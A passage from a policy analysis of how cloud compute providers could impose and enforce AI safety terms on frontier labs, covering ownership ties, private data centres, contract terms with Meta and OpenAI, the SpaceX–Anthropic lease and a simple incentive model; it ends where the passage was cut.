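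The hyperscalers have closer ties to labs than the neoclouds do, and these ties take different forms. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Where Dependence Sits* (2026), a law firm's comparison of two partnerships, notes that Microsoft has a large stake in OpenAI and rights to its intellectual property until 2032. Amazon has no comparable rights in Anthropic's technology and acts more as a supplier and distributor, though it is also a large investor. According to Augment's *Anthropic's S-1*, Amazon added $5 billion to its earlier investment in April 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more if Anthropic met commercial milestones. In the same deal, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on Amazon's cloud over ten years.

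Investors of this kind may have no vote. Anthropic explains in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) that its "strategic business partners" are the main holders of Class N shares, which carry no voting rights but are otherwise almost identical to ordinary shares. This should ease worries about a cloud company controlling a lab, but the cloud company still has a reason to enforce safety terms leniently, because a shareholder without a vote gains just as much when the lab prospers.

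### The gap left by private compute

Even a neutral cloud provider supervises only its customers. The Vanderbilt bill deliberately excludes private compute. Ramzanali argues that covering it would make the law hard to administer, because companies of every size still run their own servers, and that these servers don't distort the market in a way that calls for a remedy. He accepts that a developer could therefore still combine data centres and models in one company, and gives Meta as an example.

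Covering only companies that rent out data centres makes sense for competition policy, because a company that rents to nobody has no customers to mistreat. But safety terms with the same limit would leave out some of the largest developers. A model trained in Meta's own data centre poses the same risks as one trained in a rented one.

The exclusion might cover a large share of the labs' compute. Under the bill, Google would have to choose between its cloud business and its AI products, but it could sell Google Cloud and keep the machines that serve the rest of the company. On Epoch's central estimates, DeepMind had nearly 1 million H100 equivalents among those machines at the end of 2025. Adding the machines that Meta and SpaceX owned and used for their own labs brings the total to about 2.5 million, or 40% of the five labs' compute, none of it under a cloud contract. If Google also moved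 its business customers' use of Gemini onto its internal machines, the share would rise to about half. SpaceX would have to stop renting compute to other companies or part with its lab, and the bill would let it keep the lab.

### Anthropic Direct

The private share may also grow because labs that used to rent from clouds are arranging capacity elsewhere. In November 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced a $50 billion plan for Fluidstack to build data centres in Texas and New York suited to Anthropic's work. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Commits $50 Billion to Build AI Data Centers in US* (2025) describes this as the company's first big project of its kind outside its cloud partnerships. By June 2026, Anthropic had reportedly signed more than a dozen preliminary leases for over a gigawatt of capacity (The US News, *Anthropic explores data center leases, report says*). Under an arrangement reported that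 August, Macquarie, an Australian financial group, and GIC, a Singaporean state investment fund, own and pay for new sites that Anthropic rents (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic's new data centres. Someone else pays for them*).

Anthropic named this strategy Anthropic Direct in its October 2026 IPO prospectus. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, summarises the reasons. Amazon, Google and Microsoft supply Anthropic, invest in it, buy its models and compete with it. Anthropic warned investors that these companies might "prioritize their own compute needs" when capacity is short, and that they could learn enough about its business to improve their own competitive plans. The second warning fits the information sharing that the FTC described in its January 2025 report. Anthropic hopes to depend less on such suppliers and expects Direct to take a growing share of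 its spending.

In practice, Anthropic leases the chips and puts them in dedicated buildings that other companies run for it. *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) explains that Anthropic commits to a building early and to the chips later, so the building can take whichever of four chip families is available when it is ready. The first site opened in 2026. Anthropic owns very little of this. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, while its rent under the Direct leases comes to $125.2 billion over five years, before interest.

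Fluidstack's five data centres will have 1.43 gigawatts of computing capacity, by Epoch AI's figures. In a memo to investors, OpenAI estimated Anthropic's total capacity at the end of 2025 at 1.4 gigawatts. If both figures are about right, Anthropic will soon run as much compute outside the clouds as it had altogether a year or so earlier.

Anthropic will still depend partly on its competitors, however. Many of the chips are Google's, Google backs Fluidstack's rent, and Forlini lists potential financing of $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon, along with $42 billion from the chip company Broadcom. Google and Amazon would be helping to pay for Anthropic's move away from them. They would keep some influence as creditors or guarantors, but they could no longer suspend Anthropic's account as they could an ordinary cloud customer's.

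### Would stricter terms speed up the exits?

Enforcing safety terms would probably make developers somewhat more likely to leave cloud providers, though such terms don't seem to have caused the exits so far. Anthropic gives supply, cost and rivalry as its reasons. Analysts quoted in Fierce Network's *What does Anthropic's $50B data center project mean for hyperscalers?* similarly read the 2025 announcement of that project as a hedge against the hyperscalers and a bid for more control over supply and costs. A cloud that added costly audits or the threat of suspension would give developers another reason to leave, and they already know how to.

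Leaving a cloud provider is slow and expensive. Anthropic buys compute 12 to 18 months before it can use it, and some of its power and building contracts last 20 years. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner also points out that developers tune their models and software to particular chips, so moving training elsewhere takes a lot of engineering and may reduce performance. Compute is also scarce. Anthropic told investors that its customers consistently want more than it can supply, and a company in that position is unlikely to turn down a large block of chips just because the contract requires it to report training runs. A cloud could therefore tighten its terms considerably before a customer left, but it would have to expect the customer to plan its next data centre elsewhere.

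Neutral ownership might even slow the exits, because it would remove one of the main reasons for Direct. A cloud without a lab would have no models of its own to put ahead of Anthropic's in the queue, and no rival product that could benefit from knowing Anthropic's plans. Some of the move would still happen, because Anthropic also expects "long-term economic advantages" from it.

A neutral layer's reach depends largely on whether the terms still apply when a developer leaves the cloud. If a law imposed reporting and audits only on cloud customers, developers could avoid them by moving to private compute, which the largest could best afford. Developers would lose that reason to move if the same duties applied to their own machines.

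### Other ways to reach private compute

Private compute has suppliers too, and a government could ask some of them to enforce safety terms.

Landlords are the most obvious candidates to enforce terms at leased sites. They control the building and often the power supply, and could let an inspector attach a meter. But they depend on steady rent. Global Data Center Hub explains that banks lend money for the building because of the developer's long lease, and a landlord who shut out the tenant could soon be in default. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* mentions a 20-year lease for about 401 megawatts at TeraWulf's campus in Kentucky. Any terms missing from that lease would be hard to add before the 2040s. Landlords also cannot enforce terms on developers that own their buildings. Some of Anthropic's planned sites will have their own gas-fired generators, so the local electricity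 company may be unable to cut their power.

The operator, which runs the site from day to day, knows more than the landlord. It can see the hardware arrive and monitor its power use, which makes it the closest equivalent to a cloud provider in this arrangement. But at a dedicated site, the operator works for a single tenant, which can replace it. If the tenant controls access to the software, the operator sees even less than a cloud provider that rents out bare-metal servers.

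Chip sellers reach almost everyone, including developers with their own data centres. A seller could refuse to deliver until a developer showed a licence or an audit certificate, and it could repeat this check with every order because labs buy new chips all the time. It can't control the chips it has already sold. The sellers also aren't neutral. Google designs the chips that make up about three-quarters of its own fleet, so for DeepMind the seller and the customer belong to the same company.

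Chip leases avoid the problem of chips already sold, because the lessor still owns the hardware. In one such deal, a company set up for the purpose bought Google's chips and leases them to Anthropic. Cape Fear Advisors puts the company's debt at about $35 billion, of which Broadcom guarantees $29 billion. The lease could in principle require Anthropic to hold a valid safety certificate to keep the chips. But a company like this exists to hold assets and pay lenders. It has no engineers who could examine a training run, and its lenders would object to any clause that let it cut off the income that repays them. A developer can also spread its risk. Forkast counts seven different financing structures behind Anthropic's compute, so unless all the lessors, landlords and clouds used the same terms, Anthropic could shift work from a strict one to the others.

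A government could also impose the duties on developers directly, whoever owns the machines. Such a law would cover Google, Meta and SpaceX without breaking them up, and it would remove the incentive to leave the cloud. But the regulator would have to rely on developers' own reports unless it had the staff and the legal right to inspect their sites. With no cloud provider to check those reports or stop the machines, the regulator would also need its own meters, and it would need a legal order to halt a run, which the developer would have to be willing to obey or someone would have to be able to enforce at the site.

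## What terms do clouds impose on AI developers now, and do they enforce them?

A cloud company could impose safety terms through its acceptable use policy, which customers already accept and which the company can usually change by posting a new version. So far, providers have aimed these policies at crime, hacking and spam, and have included little about AI development. But the biggest developers often negotiate their own contracts, and OpenAI used one to remove a cloud provider's right to cut it off for misuse.

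### The standard terms

Cloud providers forbid much the same uses. AWS, whose policy dates from July 2021, bans illegal and fraudulent activity, violations of other people's rights, incitement to violence or terrorism, child sexual exploitation, attacks on computers and networks, and spam. Google Cloud has a similar list, which also applies to AI agents. CoreWeave's *Acceptable Use Policy*, last updated in September 2021, also bans cryptocurrency mining without permission. It has no clause about AI, although AI is now the company's main business. Azure's and Oracle's standard terms have long followed the same pattern. Training a powerful model without testing it would not in itself breach any of these terms.

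Cloud providers ask for little identification. To open an AWS account, a customer needs a valid email address and payment method. CoreWeave forbids customers to conceal their identity, and its *Terms of Service* also require them to declare that they are not on American sanctions lists. Such a declaration is much weaker than the ownership checks that Heim and colleagues described, because the customer supplies the answer.

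AWS's separate responsible AI policy, updated in January 2025, comes closest to imposing a testing duty. Customers who use AWS's AI services for "consequential decisions", such as medical diagnoses, hiring or lending, must assess the risks and arrange suitable testing and human oversight. If AWS asks, they must also say what they intend to use the services for and whether they comply with the policy. But the policy covers AI services that AWS provides, including other companies' models, so on a natural reading it does not apply to a developer that rents only chips and trains a model with its own software.

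The standard terms at AWS, Google Cloud and CoreWeave do not require a frontier developer to submit safety evaluations, give notice of a large training run or let an auditor examine its models. Azure and Oracle have no publicly known requirement of this kind either.

Providers' powers to act against customers are much broader than the duties they impose on them. AWS may suspend a customer immediately upon notice if it reasonably decides that the customer's use poses a security risk to any third party or could expose anyone to liability. It may also end the agreement for any reason with 30 days' notice. An archived version of AWS's service terms gives customers two business days to remove unlawful or otherwise prohibited content. CoreWeave can suspend a customer immediately if it believes in good faith that the customer broke the rules. Nebius' *Acceptable use policy* allows suspension without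 warning for illegal, harmful or fraudulent activity. Google normally warns customers first, except in a security emergency, and answers most appeals within two business days. A suspension shuts down whatever the customer is running, according to Google's *Project suspension guidelines*.

AWS could probably use the broad wording of its terms against a developer whose model was helping people attack computer systems, even without a clause about AI. But a provider with that discretion can also choose not to act. CoreWeave, for example, reserves the right to investigate suspected violations but expressly accepts no obligation to do so. A developer's rivals could not tell whether it had been treated the same way they had.

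### What Meta and OpenAI negotiated

Standard terms matter less for the largest customers. Google (2026) states that if a customer has signed an offline agreement, that agreement applies instead of the public terms. Such contracts are usually secret, but CoreWeave has filed two with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Meta signed CoreWeave's *Master Services Agreement* in December 2023, and OpenAI signed a different version in May 2025. The filings leave out the exhibits and black out some clauses. The missing text could contain a safety duty, but nothing in the published clauses suggests one.

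| Subject | CoreWeave's standard terms | Meta's contract | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | No concealment; not on sanctions lists | Accurate identification; not on sanctions lists | Accurate identification; not on sanctions lists |
| Tests of models, or reports on them | None | None in the published text | None in the published text |
| CoreWeave's access to customer data | Allowed for several purposes, including enforcing the terms | Allowed to provide the service, obey the law or deal with security and fraud | Allowed only when the law or a regulator requires it |
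| Monitoring of use | Allowed to investigate violations | CoreWeave may compile statistics on Meta's use | Only statistics about CoreWeave's own performance |
| Suspension for a forbidden use | Immediate | Probably allowed, through the attached acceptable use policy | Not allowed |
| Termination for a forbidden use | Allowed | Allowed for a material breach that Meta fails to fix | Not allowed |

Under its contract with OpenAI, CoreWeave can't suspend the service and "shall not have the right to terminate" if OpenAI uses the chips unlawfully or breaks the acceptable use policy. CoreWeave's "sole remedy" is indemnity, which means that OpenAI covers the cost of claims that third parties bring against CoreWeave. The usual cap on liability does not apply to these claims, so the sum could be large.

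The contract does let CoreWeave suspend service for unpaid bills, agreed maintenance and events outside its control. It may also suspend service to obey a court or law-enforcement order that expressly requires suspension, or a binding demand from a regulator with authority over CoreWeave. Even then, it must tell OpenAI immediately unless the law forbids it, help OpenAI challenge a law-enforcement order if OpenAI wishes, and restore service as soon as it can. The wording about regulators matters for drafting laws on compute, because an agency with authority over AI developers but not over clouds could not simply demand that CoreWeave stop a run. It would need an order addressed to the cloud.

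The limits on monitoring would also hinder checks that researchers have proposed. CoreWeave is allowed to record how much of its capacity is in use, so it could still estimate the number of operations. It would struggle to justify a classifier that distinguishes training from other work, because it doesn't need one to deliver the service. It also couldn't freely share reports with other clouds, as Seferis and Fist's method for catching divided runs requires, because even the existence of the contract is confidential. A law could override these restrictions, unlike a voluntary scheme.

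Meta's contract leaves CoreWeave in a stronger position. If CoreWeave terminates because Meta failed to fix a breach, Meta still owes the fees for the rest of the term, minus whatever CoreWeave earns by renting or selling the machines to someone else. So on paper, CoreWeave could enforce its policy against Meta without losing much money.

OpenAI's better terms may reflect its shareholding in CoreWeave or its size as a customer. The contracts don't show which, but they do show that a cloud without a frontier lab of its own gave two developers different terms on the point that matters for enforcement. CoreWeave has since signed a multiyear deal with Anthropic, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026), but the companies did not disclose precise financial terms.

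### Musk's condition for Anthropic

The clearest case of a compute owner announcing a safety condition involves a rival of the developer. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's AI company xAI and its Grok models, agreed in May 2026 to rent Anthropic all of Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis. Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (2026) put the data centre's size at more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips. Three months before the deal, Musk had called Anthropic "evil" and "misanthropic".

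*Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026) collects posts in which Musk explained his change of heart. He wrote that he was "impressed" after spending time with senior Anthropic staff to learn how they made sure Claude was good for humanity. He said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies that were "taking the right steps", but could take the chips back if a company's AI did things that "harm humanity".

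These posts describe a test for admission and a ground for removal. Both are very weak as safety terms, because Musk published no list of the right steps and no definition of harm, and the only known check was conversations with the company under review. Willison presumed that Musk would personally decide what counted as harm, and called this a new supply risk for Anthropic.

It isn't clear that the condition binds anyone. It did not appear in the press release, and whether the contract contains it is unknown (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk called Anthropic ‘evil’ 3 months ago*). The contract was not among SpaceX's public filings, and SEC staff asked the company what thought it had given to filing it (Cape Fear Advisors, *SpaceX, Adding It Up*). A company can keep an ordinary business contract out of its filings unless its business depends substantially on that contract. SpaceX argued that it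 did not need to file the agreements because either side could end them on 90 days' notice (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Anthropic and SpaceX*).

The deal had commercial motives. Grok did not need all of Colossus 1, and SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public. Axios cited a report that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though technical problems as well as low demand might have been the cause. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's reporting on delays and mismatched chips when SpaceX tried to connect the site to its other data centres. An analyst whom Roytburg interviewed thought Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of chips to sit idle. SpaceX would therefore have lost money if a safety review had led it to reject Anthropic.

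#### How long is the lease?

SpaceX's share prospectus first made the terms public. Willison (2026) quotes the passage, in which Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029 for capacity at Colossus 1 and its larger successor, Colossus 2. Either party could end the agreement with 90 days' notice.

In late May, Musk described a much shorter commitment, a 180-day lease that either side could then cancel with 90 days' notice, according to The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*. Musk wrote that SpaceX had asked for the short term and "might need it back at some point" if compute became very scarce. Both accounts could be true if the payments were to run until 2029 unless someone left earlier, but the prospectus had not mentioned the first 180 days. The Next Web calculated that the deal would be worth $45 billion over three years and at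 most $7.5 billion over six months.

The lease's maximum value had grown to $84.5 billion by late September, according to Anthropic's share prospectus, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议* (2026), a Chinese news report that drew on Reuters. Further amendments up to October raised the maximum to $120.5 billion, according to a November report from the Chinese business news site 钛媒体, *Anthropic披露：已与SpaceX签订最高1205亿美元英伟达GPU算力协议* (2026). Anthropic expected SpaceX to deliver all the capacity by December 2026, at about $3.1 billion a month. Either side can still leave on 90 days' notice, but only after an initial period in which neither can cancel. Cape Fear Advisors calculated that the first notice could come in January 2027 under one agreement and in March 2027 under the other, so the earliest exits would be in early April and at the end of May.

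The right to leave for any reason makes a separate safety clause partly redundant. Once the initial period ends, SpaceX can take back the chips without having to prove any harm, though the three months' notice would be far too slow for an emergency. It could present a commercial decision as a safety measure, or act on a safety worry without admitting to one. Before then, it can't use the exit clause, so if Musk's condition is missing from the contract, SpaceX may have no right to stop Anthropic's work over safety.

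Money also makes enforcement less likely. At $3.1 billion a month, Anthropic would pay SpaceX about $37 billion a year, twice SpaceX's total revenue of $18.7 billion in 2025. SpaceX may therefore never risk this income to enforce safety terms consistently. Musk could still decide to bear the loss, however. One investor told Roytburg that there was an 80% chance of the deal lasting two years and attributed the remaining doubt to Musk's habit of changing course, so Anthropic has reason to worry about a sudden withdrawal.

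Musk's posts referred to AI companies in general, so the condition should also cover SpaceX's other cloud customers. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*). Google pays $920 million a month and can leave on 90 days' notice from 2027 (Kowalski, 2026, *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute*). Google, like Anthropic, competes with Grok. In a dispute over harm, Musk would be judging a competitor's model while training Grok, which no outside cloud provider can switch off.

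### Customers that clouds have cut off

Clouds have acted against prominent customers, but the best-known cases did not involve training AI models. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, AWS gave about a day's warning before suspending Parler, a social network popular with supporters of Donald Trump. AWS had sent Parler 98 examples of posts that encouraged violence and concluded that Parler could not moderate such posts effectively.

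Parler sued AWS, arguing that the contract entitled it to 30 days' notice and that AWS had treated it more harshly than Twitter, another customer. A federal judge refused to order AWS to restore the service. Parler was back online about a month later with another host.

AWS could build its case without inspecting private data because anyone could read the posts. Microsoft had a harder time checking for violations in 2025. In May, a review found no evidence that the Israeli military had broken Microsoft's terms, which forbid using its services for mass surveillance of civilians, but Microsoft acknowledged that it couldn't see how customers used its software on their own servers. In August, the Guardian, working with two Israeli publications, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, had stored recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure.

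After the Guardian's report, Microsoft opened a second review. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that reviewers had respected the customer's privacy by not looking at its content. They relied on Microsoft's own business records, including accounts, internal documents and staff messages. Those records supported parts of the report, such as the Israeli defence ministry's use of AI services and of storage in the Netherlands. In September, Microsoft disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry but continued its other work for the ministry.

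Microsoft enforced its terms using the kind of records that Heim and colleagues considered most practical, but only after journalists had identified what to investigate. By then, according to the Guardian, the unit had already moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre and planned to put it on AWS. A developer in the middle of a training run would find it much harder to switch providers, but its violations would also be harder to detect. Parler's posts were public and sources told reporters about Unit 8200's project, whereas a lab that skips a safety test before release may leave nothing for an outsider to notice.

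### Refusing to host a model

Clouds do sometimes test AI models when they sell them, but not when they only rent chips to the developers. Microsoft's Azure AI Foundry, for example, offers business customers models from many developers. A cloud that hosts a model this way lists it in its own catalogue, runs it for customers and can filter its inputs and outputs.

Microsoft added xAI's Grok 3 to its Azure catalogue in May 2025. That July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praise of Hitler on X. In August, the Verge reported, citing unnamed sources, that Microsoft had run red-team tests on the newer Grok 4 and had become cautious about offering it because the results were so poor. Microsoft nevertheless made Grok 4 available on Azure in late September, with its own content filters. The reports suggest that Microsoft tested the model and delayed a wider release, but they do not show that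 xAI had to change how it trained Grok.

Microsoft also could not have stopped that training by keeping Grok out of its catalogue, because xAI had its own data centres. xAI would have lost only some business customers and some respectability. The risk of such losses may still give a developer that needs the cloud's sales channel an incentive to improve a model, and the cloud doesn't have to interrupt anybody's work. Microsoft is hardly a neutral judge, though, because it has a stake in OpenAI.

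Hosting also lets a cloud watch for misuse after a model's release. AWS tells customers of Bedrock, its service for using other companies' models, that it may run automated checks for breaches of its own policies or the model developer's. In the second case, AWS enforces the developer's rules on the model's users.

### Security demands that labs make of clouds

The detailed duties in frontier compute contracts mostly fall on the cloud provider. OpenAI's contract requires CoreWeave to meet recognised industry standards for security, monitor its systems for suspicious activity, report breaches and keep OpenAI's data no longer than agreed security rules allow. CoreWeave needs OpenAI's approval before it hands core parts of the service to an outside subcontractor. If OpenAI wants stricter security, CoreWeave must provide it at an agreed price unless this is technically or commercially impracticable.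 OpenAI may also test CoreWeave's systems for weaknesses if it shares the results, whereas CoreWeave's ordinary customers need written consent to do so.

Meta negotiated something close to an audit right. It can ask CoreWeave about its security and privacy practices from time to time, and may cut off CoreWeave's access to Meta's data if CoreWeave doesn't reasonably cooperate or if Meta reasonably decides that CoreWeave has broken the agreement. The proposed safety terms would work in much the same way, except that the cloud would ask the developer for answers and evidence and could cut off the developer's access.

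Labs make these demands because a finished model is a set of files, the weights, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Several labs have published safety frameworks that commit them to stronger protection as their models become more capable. Anthropic began applying the third level of safeguards in its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, to its most capable model in May 2025. The security measures in this level, called ASL-3, were meant to stop most thieves, including criminal gangs, from stealing the weights.

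Anthropic runs its models in data centres that belong to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so critics asked whether the commitment covered the people who work there. One critic argued that a cloud company could probably extract the weights if its executives supported the attempt, and that Anthropic was therefore not meeting its own standard. Anthropic replied that ASL-3 protections applied in every environment where it deployed its models, including clouds. It also pointed to a May 2025 change that excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers the standard had to stop.

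The critic took this to mean that Anthropic counted a cloud's employees as insiders and its executives as sophisticated insiders. That would make the policy consistent, but few readers would guess that "insider" covered another company's staff, let alone a competitor's. The critic wanted an explicit exception for major compute providers, or at least a definition of "insider." Anthropic did not publish details of its arrangements with particular clouds, and a security team has fair reasons to keep them private. The critic also thought a cloud's executives might have a motive to steal a model and could succeed, while Anthropic apparently considered undetected theft unlikely.

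If the critic is right about the danger, who owns the cloud matters for security. Google and SpaceX could each learn a great deal from a copy of Claude's weights, while an unaffiliated cloud would have no competing model to improve. But its technicians would have the same physical access to the machines, and a thief could bribe them just as easily.

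## Do integrated clouds relax the conditions for their own labs?

The best evidence of favouritism would be a cloud enforcing the same safety term more strictly against an outside developer than against its own lab. For example, it might suspend a customer for starting a large training run without an audit certificate, but let its own lab carry on without one. The two developers would have to be in similar positions, since a frontier model deserves more scrutiny than a small research model, whoever built it. The comparison would also have to include clouds without labs. CoreWeave has no frontier lab, yet it gave OpenAI softer terms than it gave Meta, so unequal treatment doesn't prove that a cloud is protecting its own lab.

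No publicly known case meets this test. One reason is that the clouds' standard terms contain few safety duties an owner could waive. An exemption inside a company also leaves little trace, because a lab that escapes a rule has no reason to complain, whereas a customer that loses its service can sue, as Parler did. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that integrated clouds are fair.

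An integrated cloud can treat its own lab differently from rival labs in three ways. The terms may not cover its lab, because they are part of a customer contract, and a company doesn't normally sign a contract with its own division. The owner may waive a rule that does cover the lab in order to release a product sooner. Or the owner may enforce the rules more strictly against rivals, for instance by taking months to check a competitor's documents and days to check its own lab's.

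Heim and colleagues warned about the gap in coverage, writing that an AI company should not be able to escape the duties by calling its use of compute internal or by failing to identify itself as a customer. They preferred the term "compute provider" to "cloud" partly because it includes companies such as Meta that supply computing power mainly to themselves. The warning matters a great deal for Google, because if a rule covered only cloud customers, Google could avoid it by moving a training run from Google Cloud to its internal machines.

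A law could close the gap by requiring an integrated cloud to treat its own lab as a customer. The lab would open an account, declare its large jobs and file the same certificates as everyone else, and the data centre's staff would count its operations the same way. An inspector could then compare the lab's file with an outside developer's.

### A simple model of the incentives

The calculation below uses invented figures, in billions of dollars a year, only to illustrate how ownership might affect the incentives to enforce.

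Suppose a cloud must decide whether to withhold chips from a developer that has not produced a required audit certificate. The cloud earns a margin of 4 from the developer, after subtracting the cost of serving it. If the cloud enforces the term, there is a 20% chance that the developer leaves, so enforcement costs 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 on average. If the cloud waives the term, it risks lawsuits and a damaged reputation from any harm the model does, at an expected cost of 0.3. An unaffiliated cloud loses more by enforcing the term, so it waives it.

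For an integrated cloud, the same customer is also a competitor. Suppose the rival's trouble is worth 0.6 to the cloud's own lab. The cloud would then lose 0.9 by waiving the term (the original 0.3 plus the 0.6 it passes up), so it enforces the term. If its own lab has no certificate, the lab won't leave, but a delay would mean a loss of 1.0. The cloud would also bear more of the damage if its own lab's model did harm, say 0.5, but that is still less than the loss from delay, so it waives the term.

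| Case | Cost of enforcing | Cost of waiving, no law | Decision | Cost of waiving, expected penalty of 1.0 | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaffiliated cloud, outside developer | 0.8 | 0.3 | Waives | 1.3 | Enforces |
| Integrated cloud, rival developer | 0.8 | 0.9 | Enforces | 1.9 | Enforces |
| Integrated cloud, own lab | 1.0 | 0.5 | Waives | 1.5 | Enforces |

In symbols, a cloud enforces the term against an outside developer when

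H + G + P > q × M

H is the cloud's expected cost from harm caused by the model, G is its gain from a rival's trouble (zero for an unaffiliated cloud), P is the expected legal penalty for waiving the term, q is the chance that the developer leaves, and M is the margin. When the developer is the cloud owner's own lab, the owner compares H + P with the cost of delay.

Separating the cloud from the lab removes G and takes the decision about the lab away from its owner, but it leaves H, q and M unchanged. With these figures, a separate cloud would treat all developers equally by enforcing the term against none of them. A law has more effect, because any expected penalty above 0.5 makes the cloud enforce the term in all three cases.

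The answer depends on the figures used. If the chance of losing the customer is below 7.5%, an unaffiliated cloud enforces the term without any law, and the chance could well be that low when chips are scarce. But Forlini reports that Anthropic has spent years building software that assigns its work to different chips at different clouds. Anthropic could therefore probably move part of its work away from a strict provider without leaving altogether.

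Even an unaffiliated cloud may treat large and small customers differently. Enforcing the term against a small developer with a margin of 1 costs the cloud only 0.2, less than the 0.3 it risks by waiving the term. The cloud would be strict with the small developer and lenient with the large one. Neutrality leads to equal terms only among customers that are worth about the same to the cloud.

An integrated cloud has less reason to hurt a rival lab if it owns a stake in it. If enforcement would reduce the rival's value by 3, a cloud with 14% of the shares, roughly what Alphabet held in Anthropic in 2025, would lose 0.42 on them. Its gain from the rival's trouble would fall from 0.6 to 0.18 and its cost of waiving the term would fall to 0.48, so it would waive the term for the rival too. An integrated cloud can also be stricter than a neutral one. If harm by its own lab would cost it 1.2 instead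 of 0.5, it would enforce the term and accept the delay, while the neutral cloud would still waive the term for its customers.

The penalty may also be too small. In a close race between labs, the loss from a delay might be 3, and the expected penalty would have to exceed 2.5 to outweigh it. A fine of 5 with a 20% chance of detection gives an expected penalty of 1.0. If an exemption inside a company has only a 4% chance of being detected, the same fine gives an expected penalty of 0.2, and the owner still exempts its lab because its expected loss is 0.7 if it does and 1.0 if it doesn't. A law that sets the same fine for everyone could therefore leave the in-house lab better off, unless inspectors scrutinize in-house use more closely.

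### Google and Amazon

Google most resembles the integrated cloud in the model. It owns a frontier lab, DeepMind, and rents chips to Anthropic, which competes with DeepMind. Yet no public record shows Google Cloud holding an outside developer to a safety term while excusing DeepMind, or being stricter with DeepMind than with its customers. There is also no known case of Amazon Web Services excusing Amazon's own models from a safety term it enforced on an outside developer.

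The evidence about both companies concerns commercial dealings. Anthropic warned investors in a prospectus that its cloud suppliers might put their own compute needs first, but a prospectus lists possible risks, so the warning isn't evidence that they have done so. The FTC's finding that a cloud company gave a large AI partner chips ahead of a startup is stronger because it concerns actual conduct. It still shows only that a cloud favoured a partner when allocating scarce chips, which did the cloud little harm, whereas waiving a safety term would expose it to blame if something went wrong.

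Ramzanali notes that the hyperscalers' parent companies supply, buy from, compete with and invest in their own cloud customers. These roles create conflicting incentives. If Amazon suspended Anthropic's service, it could lose income, damage its investment and interrupt its use of Anthropic's models. In Amazon's case, leniency towards a partner may therefore be a bigger worry than leniency towards the in-house lab.

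Google and Amazon both joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of May 2024 as developers. Sixteen companies promised governments that they would assess and manage severe risks from their most capable models. Each company's promises cover its own models and don't oblige its cloud to hold customers to the same standard, so they can't show whether the cloud treats its own lab and its customers alike.

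### Microsoft's rules for its own lab

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) sets detailed rules for the company's in-house models. Under these rules, Microsoft screens its most advanced models for general abilities during the main phase of training, after that phase, after later refinement and before release. It repeats the screening at least every six months. If a model shows frontier-level ability, Microsoft assesses in more depth whether it could help someone build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, assist serious cyberattacks or do expert work such as AI research on its own.

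Microsoft rates each of these risks as low, medium, high or critical. It must add safeguards to bring any high or critical rating down to medium or low, and it promises to pause development and deployment if it can't reduce a risk enough. It also tracks harmful manipulation and loss of control, but it is still working out how to test for loss of control and how much of that risk to accept.

Azure has no publicly known requirement of this kind for a developer that only rents chips. When Microsoft further trains another company's model, it screens the model if that training used more than a third of the computation that went into the original. If it doesn't know the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. An outside developer could do the same training on rented Azure chips without going through Microsoft's assessment.

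On paper, then, Microsoft is stricter with its own lab than with its customers. This is evidence against the simple claim that integrated clouds are lenient with their own labs, but it isn't the comparison the test requires. Microsoft wrote the framework as a model developer, and matched its scope to laws in the European Union, California and New York that also apply to other large developers. An outside lab may well have similar duties, enforced by a regulator rather than by its cloud provider.

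Microsoft also decides whether it has complied. Senior executives, or people they appoint, give final approval to a release based on a recommendation that the model's benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Experts outside the model's development team decide whether to bring in external evaluators, and internal auditors and the board oversee the process. These arrangements may restrain an impatient lab, but none gives anyone outside Microsoft the power to stop a release.

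Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) counts nearly 2,500 pre-release reviews of generative AI products and features between July 2025 and June 2026. It also counts more than 450 reviews of "sensitive uses", which Microsoft's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework* defines as uses that could significantly affect people, for example their physical safety or human rights. Staff must report such uses to the company's Office of Responsible AI. Nearly 30% of the sensitive-use reviews concerned custom systems for customers, so Microsoft applies some of its internal rules to work for outsiders. But it was helping to build those systems, and so was much more closely involved than a company that only rents out chips. The counts also don't show how often a reviewer made a team stop or wait.

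Microsoft's leaders have also made broader promises. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs its AI division, has said the company would halt a system that might go rogue, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Will Halt Potential Rogue AI Systems, Says Microsoft AI Chief*. But Suleyman also wants Microsoft to be "self-sufficient in AI" and to train frontier models of all sizes, which would make any delay more damaging to the company. In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code that requires its AI never to resist correction or shutdown, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Never resist correction, shutdown'* (2026). The code covers the AI's behavior but doesn't specify who may order a shutdown, or whether Microsoft would give that order to its own lab as readily as to a customer.

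### The GPT-4 test in India

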